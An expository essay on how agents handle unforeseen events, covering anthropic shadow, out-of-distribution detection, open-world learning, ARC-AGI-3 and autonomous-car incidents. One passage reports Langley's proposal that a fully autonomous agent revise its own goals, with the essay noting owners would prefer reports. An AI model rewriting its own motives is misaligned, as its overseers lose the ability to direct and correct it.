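An agent's record of its own experience contains only events that it survived. Suppose a company sends out 1,000 robots for 100 trips each, and every trip has a 1 percent chance of destroying the robot. About 366 robots complete all their trips, and their logs cover 36,600 trips without a fatal accident. An engineer who reads only these logs and applies the rule of three will conclude that fewer than 1 trip in 12,000 is fatal. This error is called survivorship bias, and the engineer can correct it by also counting the robots that didn't return.

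A single surviving robot can't count the others, but it is less likely to be misled than the engineer. Its 100 safe trips rule out only fatality rates above 3 percent, and the true rate is lower than that. The engineer's mistake is to select the successful robots afterward and treat them as an unselected sample.

People are in a similar position when they estimate how often asteroids or giant volcanoes threaten life on Earth. If such an event had wiped out their ancestors, nobody would be here to study the geological record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the record therefore makes these disasters look rarer than they are.

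In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a huge eruption has a 50 percent chance of occurring in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,100 planets like Earth, 550 would have no eruption. The other 550 would have one, and people would survive on 55 of them. Of the 605 planets that still had people, 55, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records. For disasters that nobody survives, the records contain no cases, and Ćirković and colleagues say people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

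They point to a chart of known impact craters on Earth, which shows almost no very large recent ones. The clearest exception is Chicxulub, about 65 million years old. In their view, the gap doesn't show that giant impacts are unlikely, because people couldn't have observed one in the recent past. The argument applies less where there is other evidence. For example, astronomers can look for dangerous asteroids directly and estimate the risk from passing stars by studying the Sun's neighborhood.

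### Does the shadow exist?

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this supposed bias cancels out. Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors should expect to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate implies. But long survival is evidence that the rate is low, and this exactly offsets the effect.

Suppose people have survived 11 periods and find one eruption in the record. They compare two possible eruption rates, 1 in 2 and 1 in 11, and they again have a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption.

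| Evidence | Chance if the rate is 1 in 2 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 11 | Which rate it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| They survived 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Given survival, there was one eruption | 39% | 10% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

The second row contains the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. It favors the higher rate, but the first row outweighs it. The final ratio is the same as if the eruptions had been harmless, because the chance of surviving a given number of eruptions is the same under both rates. People who know how many eruptions there were can therefore estimate the rate as they would estimate the bias of a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses.

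Thomas uses a story to defend treating survival as evidence, even though nobody on Earth could have observed anything else. Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on Mars, where there are no deadly eruptions. Jill could have found Earth dead, but she finds it alive, with the same past eruptions that Jack sees, so she can reasonably infer that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about Earth's history that she does. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack, and it is hard to see why that should change his estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

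Thomas also considers a researcher who picks ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, since centenarians who eat badly haven't had one either. But if the researcher had chosen ten people at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence. Jack's case differs from that of the hand-picked centenarians because nobody searched among dead and living planets and then assigned him to a living one.

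A defender of the shadow could dispute how Jack should reason about being one person among many. Deadly eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live. On some views, a person who starts out not knowing who they are and then finds out should give more credence to worlds with fewer people, and so to worlds with more fatal eruptions. Thomas expects this to remain controversial, but he replies that ordinary reasoning about a coin shouldn't depend on how many people will exist as a result of the toss. That seems right. The figure of 5.5 concerns a different question, how often survivors will find an eruption in their past if the true rate is already known.

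An agent can therefore learn something about fatal events from having survived, provided the danger was there all along at a roughly constant rate. Humanity has existed for about 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 7 in 100,000 chance of ending it each year, its chance of lasting this long would have been less than one in a million. This reasoning doesn't apply to a danger that first arose last year, or to a robot facing two doors it has never opened.

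## How do agents detect and handle surprises in practice?

Most surprises don't disable the agent. An agent that failed to foresee an event can still limit the harm if it notices that something is wrong, responds in time, and corrects its model before it encounters such an event again.

### How does a program notice that something is new?

An input is out-of-distribution for a system if it is unlike the system's training data. A detector scores each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

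Many detectors use a network's confidence as the score. Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs. It computes a raw score z for each class and converts the two scores into probabilities:

p(cat) = e^z(cat) / (e^z(cat) + e^z(dog))

Raw scores of 4 for cat and 1 for dog give "cat" a probability of 95 percent. The detector takes the larger of the two probabilities and raises an alarm if it is below, say, 80 percent. Other detectors use the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the raw scores. They measure how far a photograph's features lie from those of the training photographs. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) also describes detectors that measure how badly a network reconstructs the input, and others that generate artificial unusual inputs to help separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

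Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these scores can be high or low for reasons unrelated to novelty. A photograph of a cat and a dog together might get raw scores of 2.0 for cat and 1.8 for dog. The network is then only 55 percent confident, which sets off the alarm even though the training data contained plenty of such pictures. An airplane might share some feature that the network uses to tell cats from dogs. If it gets raw scores of 5 for cat and 0 for dog, the network is 99 percent confident that the airplane is a cat, and the alarm does not go off.

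Li and colleagues tested detectors of unfamiliar images on 14 image networks, with thresholds set to let through 95 percent of familiar images. On average, the confidence-based detectors also let through more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones. In another test, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, so it never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and then showed it dogs. Given one familiar image and one dog, a feature-based detector would identify the dog as the unfamiliar one about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

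One remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Detection improves only slowly as networks get larger. In a hard test, any detector based on the features of the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data, would still have an error above 5 percent.

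Another remedy is to compare several plausible versions of a model and treat disagreement among them as a sign of novelty. This becomes less reliable as familiar data accumulate, because the versions come to agree about everything, including unfamiliar inputs. An agent with a long and uneventful record would therefore be the least likely to detect novelty this way.

*OODBench* (2026) argues that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data is ill-defined for models that learn from images and text across the web, because the usual definition assumes a fixed list of known classes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2026) proves that if a detector pools everything it has learned so far, its false-positive rate on earlier environments can rise but cannot fall as it learns new ones.

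### Why no detector works everywhere

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem that explains part of this difficulty. The paper calls detection learnable if a single method's error approaches the lowest achievable error as its training data grow, whatever the familiar and novel inputs are. The theorem shows that detection is not learnable if every combination of familiar and novel inputs is possible.

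Novelty is hard to detect mainly because familiar and novel scenes can look the same. Suppose a warehouse robot sees a plain cardboard box in 10 percent of familiar scenes and 50 percent of novel ones, and the boxes all look the same. If only 1 percent of its scenes are novel, treating every box as familiar causes errors in 0.5 percent of scenes, while treating every box as novel causes errors in 9.9 percent. If half of its scenes are novel, the error rates are 25 percent and 5 percent, so the second rule is better. The choice of rule therefore depends on how common novel scenes are, which the robot can't learn from more of the same training data because the data contain only familiar scenes.

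Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs never look alike. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened that result but found conditions under which detection works. If every novel input differs from every familiar one by more than a known distance τ, the robot can accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It will then never accept a novel input, and it will wrongly reject fewer familiar ones as its examples accumulate. Like the agent that asked its mentor whenever no recorded case was similar enough, the robot needs a designer to supply the measure of similarity.

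Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on many standard tests, despite the theorem, because the novel images in those tests happen to lie far from familiar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that designers need different detectors for different situations. To choose one, designers need some idea of what the surprises will look like.

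### Is it new, or is it dangerous?

Novelty is an unreliable sign of danger, since a strange shadow may be harmless and a familiar cup may be about to fall off a table. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, therefore tried to detect approaching failure instead of novelty. OpenVLA is a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In a simulator, it completed 57 of 100 tasks with a clear view and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

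Mahato and Ren trained a simple monitor to use the network's internal activity to recognize the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed attempts, it ranked such a step above an ordinary one about 97 percent of the time, but it raised an average of 3.3 warnings per attempt when the view was clear. The 97 percent figure is probably optimistic, because they tested the monitor on the same tasks and starting positions they used to train it. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the figure fell to 69 percent.

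Frequent false alarms are hard to avoid when danger is rare. Suppose one moment in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor raises an alarm in 95 percent of dangerous moments and 5 percent of ordinary ones. Fewer than 2 percent of its alarms will be real. An engineer can raise the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more dangerous moments. The engineer can instead have the system check before it acts, but this uses time it may need.

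### How can an agent repair its model?

In what Langley (2022) calls open-world learning, an agent must work out when its world changed and what new knowledge would make its performance acceptable again. The agent isn't told about the change and can gather only a little experience afterward. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* gives the example of a drone exploring the Amazon rainforest when a spider's web tangles one of its rotors, a large bird attacks it, or humidity short-circuits its camera controls.

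Langley argues that this requires a strong inductive bias, meaning built-in preferences that limit which models a learner considers. A learner with a stronger bias needs fewer examples. The drone's old model provides some of this bias. If only one thing has changed, the drone can keep most of what it knows and look for a small repair.

Langley proposes fixing the types of knowledge a physical agent can have: concepts for objects and their relations, maps of places, skills that describe what the agent's own actions do, and processes that change the world without it. The agent compares its predictions with its observations. If the mismatch is large enough, it generates several possible changes to this knowledge and evaluates them. For example, a drone can describe a web on its rotor as a new kind of object that interferes with a skill. The agent could not account for an event that fits none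 of these types, and a change that affected everything at once would make its old model much less useful as a starting point.

Even a drone that understands the damage to its rotor completely might be unable to finish its mission. Langley thinks a fully autonomous agent should then be able to revise its own motives, as an Olympic runner with a ruined knee might take up golf or mentor younger athletes. He admits that such an agent could decide to value whatever happens, and suggests requiring changes to be gradual. Most owners would probably prefer a drone that reports the damage and lets someone else choose the new goal.

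### Adding a variable nobody gave it

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that adds new variables to its model. In the main example, the agent grows barley. It knows about grain varieties, fertilizer, soil and rain, and after several harvests it has a good idea of what works. Then one year many of its crops are deformed. A neighbor explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide protects against it.

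The agent chooses the action a with the highest expected reward, given its observations e:

EU(a | e) = Σ Pr(s | a, e) × R(s)

The sum runs over the outcomes s that the agent can represent, and R(s) is the reward for each. Suppose a healthy crop is worth 100 and an infected one 20. If the fungus infects 60 percent of untreated fields in a hot year, planting without fungicide is worth 52. If fungicide costs 10 and cuts the infection rate to 5 percent, planting with it is worth 86. But before the neighbor speaks, the agent has no variable for fungus and no action for spraying, so it can't compare the two options.

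Afterward, the agent has to fit the new variable into a record that doesn't contain it. It can't find out which earlier harvests had fungus, but it infers that it never sprayed, because Innes and colleagues assume that it can't perform an action it doesn't know about. It then changes its old model as little as the evidence allows. In simulations with randomly generated problems, the agent learned the best policy even when it started out unaware of variables critical to success. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) extends the method to sequences of decisions.

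The agent relies heavily on its neighbor, who knows the whole problem and always gives sincere, competent and relevant advice. It learns the concept of a fungus from the neighbor, as the roulette player learns about 00 from the croupier, and Innes and colleagues think it would be unlikely to discover one by planting more barley. Once told, the agent can take in this unknown kind of event without having to start learning again from nothing.

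### Games whose rules change

In 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a program called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which introduced the problem that Langley describes. Research teams built agents for settings such as Monopoly and two video games, one similar to Angry Birds and the other a crafting game based on Minecraft. Other teams then changed the games without warning and tested whether the agents noticed and how well they played afterward.

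RAPid-Learn addresses the same problem in a grid world inspired by Minecraft. Its agent follows a plan until an action fails. It then uses trial and error to learn a new action that lets the plan continue, so it doesn't have to relearn the whole task. It needed less practice than agents that learned by trial and error alone. This is the kind of small repair that Langley recommends, although it assumes that the agent can fail repeatedly without serious consequences while it learns.

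### Games that come without rules

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games, tests how quickly a player can work out unfamiliar rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, explains that players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. The games require no language or specialist knowledge, only the kind of basic ideas people have about objects.

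According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public tried the games, and at least two people solved each one. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games is based on this result and doesn't describe how well a typical person does. On the 25 games for which it published full records, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. Everyone who tried the easiest game solved it, while only 2 of the 14 people who tried one of the hardest did.

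AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 percent to 100 percent within 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 a score of 0.18 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent in July and GPT-6.2 at 100 percent in November, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 99.09 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97.72 percent. A score of 100 percent means that the model completed every level using about as many actions as the median person who completed it, or fewer. The score therefore measures how much experience a player needs.

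*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, compares an earlier model with people in more detail. At its highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

The scores depend greatly on what the model can remember. In the foundation's standard setup, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write and scored at most 62.7 percent. It scored 99.9 percent in a second setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2 also needed the second setup to reach 100 percent. ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should succeed in the standard one. But human players remember their reasoning from one move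 to the next, so the second setup seems closer to the conditions people played under.

Astra's records show that it wrote down the rules of each game in a compact code of its own. In a separate test with programming tools, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It started with a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat, and then a model of the patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what it observed. This is close to what AERA's designers wanted, a system that builds new models when its predictions fail.

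A smaller model can also do much of this. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tested its ideas about a game with short bursts of actions. It used files to store the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had rejected and the programs it could reuse. It scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games.

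Langley wrote in 2022 that mainstream machine learning was ill suited to rapid adaptation because it needed many labeled examples or many runs in a simulator. The best models no longer have this limitation, at least in these games. His argument about inductive bias may still be right, since pretraining probably gives the models the biases that let them learn from so few moves.

ARC-AGI-3 leaves out some of what makes surprises hard to handle. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have closed-ended rules and goals. Players know from the first move that they don't know the rules, so unlike the agents in SAIL-ON, they don't have to notice a change. A bad move in a puzzle game only makes the player less efficient.

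### A pedestrian outside a crossing

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 meters away and traveling at about 44 miles per hour. Braking as hard as the car in the earlier example, it could have stopped in less than 30 meters.

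The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to the investigators, its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated her as standing still or moving along the lane instead of across it.

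With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified a collision hazard. It then held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber's engineers had built in to stop the car from reacting to false alarms. The safety operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone. The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

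Uber's engineers knew that people cross roads between crosswalks, but the software could only partly represent such an event. It had categories for pedestrians and bicycles, but could not represent a pedestrian whose goal was to cross at that place. More miles of driving would not have fixed this without a change to the design.

The software could still represent an object getting closer to the car's path, which was enough to justify braking. Its changing classifications were also a sign that it had not reliably identified the object, and a program can easily count such changes. One rule that Marron and colleagues propose is "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". A car with this rule could have avoided the collision without recognizing a pedestrian.

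### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

Slowing down can be unsafe for others. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and made traffic jams worse, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it should go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of them waited in the road for a response. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

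Deferring to a mentor works only if the mentor has time to answer. A dark traffic light was a known kind of event, and the cars had a suitable response to it, but the scale was a surprise. Suppose the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and usually get 10. If a power cut raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. Each car behaves as it would on any other day, but the arrangement fails because the requests are no longer independent.

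Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should help in the next power cut, but it may not help when some other event confuses many cars at once. For that, the company would need spare staff or a rule for what a car should do when nobody answers its request for help.

A fast reaction can limit the harm when a surprise is of a known kind and an ordinary scale. In January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and was hit by a Waymo car, suffering minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and estimated with its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. A car that approached more slowly would have done less harm, and double-parked cars outside a school are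 reason enough to slow down before any child appears.

### Designing for events nobody listed

Marron and colleagues give further reasons why some events will always go unpredicted. Developers deliberately leave out some unlikely events to save time and money. Attackers search for whatever the developers didn't prepare for and tend to find it, which is a practical version of Putnam's method for defeating a predictor.

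Most of their design principles require extra abilities that a machine wouldn't need on a normal day. If a large unknown object blocks a factory vehicle's path, the vehicle could look it up online and nudge it gently to find out whether it is an empty cardboard box, but only if it has suitable sensors and perhaps an arm. A machine should also keep track of whether its actions are working, unlike a fly that keeps hitting the same window. It can copy others, as some of the drivers in Japan probably did when they turned around without having seen the tsunami. And it should let passers-by help, for instance by warning it of danger ahead, since it may not realize that it needs help.

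These ideas are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them, and they can conflict. A San Francisco robotaxi that slowed down and asked for help was following two of them. Copying the cars around it might have got it through the intersection sooner, but copying is a bad idea when the other drivers are wrong.

Car makers also have a formal standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, for hazards that arise when nothing breaks but the design turns out to be inadequate. The Uber crash is an example, since the sensors worked but the design left out jaywalkers. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Under it, developers should redesign the system to deal with known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones by analysis, simulation and road tests. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

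"Unknown" has a broader meaning in the standard than in "event of an unknown kind". A mattress on a foggy bridge is an unknown scenario if no developer has thought of it, even if the software can represent mattresses, fog and bridges. Searching can uncover many such scenarios, though a heavy tail of hazards would limit how much safer the search makes the car.

### Can a simulator surprise its makers?

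Simulation lets developers search for surprises much faster than they could on real roads. In February 2026, Waymo introduced its World Model, a neural network that generates what a car's cameras and laser scanners would record in a given scene. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive environments. Engineers can describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant on the road.

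Waymo's cars have hardly any experience of elephants, but Genie 3, the model underlying Waymo's World Model, learned from a huge collection of videos. The World Model therefore gives the cars inherited experience, much as storms from other regions helped GraphCast forecast the rain in Dubai. Engineers can use it to see how a car would respond to an elephant, but someone at Waymo had to think of that scene first. If engineers choose every scene, the simulator covers only what they can imagine.

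A simulator can also combine things at random, much as the immune system builds its receptors, so engineers don't have to imagine each combination. They don't have to know in advance which combinations are dangerous either, because a program can run millions of scenes and report every collision. Marron and colleagues also suggest examining simulation runs for unexpected patterns and looking more closely at anything that seems too simple, such as pedestrians who all behave alike.

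A simulator can produce scenes its makers never imagined, but not events that depend on something its model leaves out, just as no sequence of codes in Rovatsos's model of the hotel safe ends with a thief carrying the safe away. A model trained on a large part of the world's video leaves out much less than a hand-written one, but its omissions are harder to find. The model may also be wrong about how things behave. If real elephants charge at cars and simulated ones wander off, a car that passes the test may be less safe than its developers think. A simulator whose pedestrians crossed only at crosswalks would have given Uber's engineers no reason to change their software.
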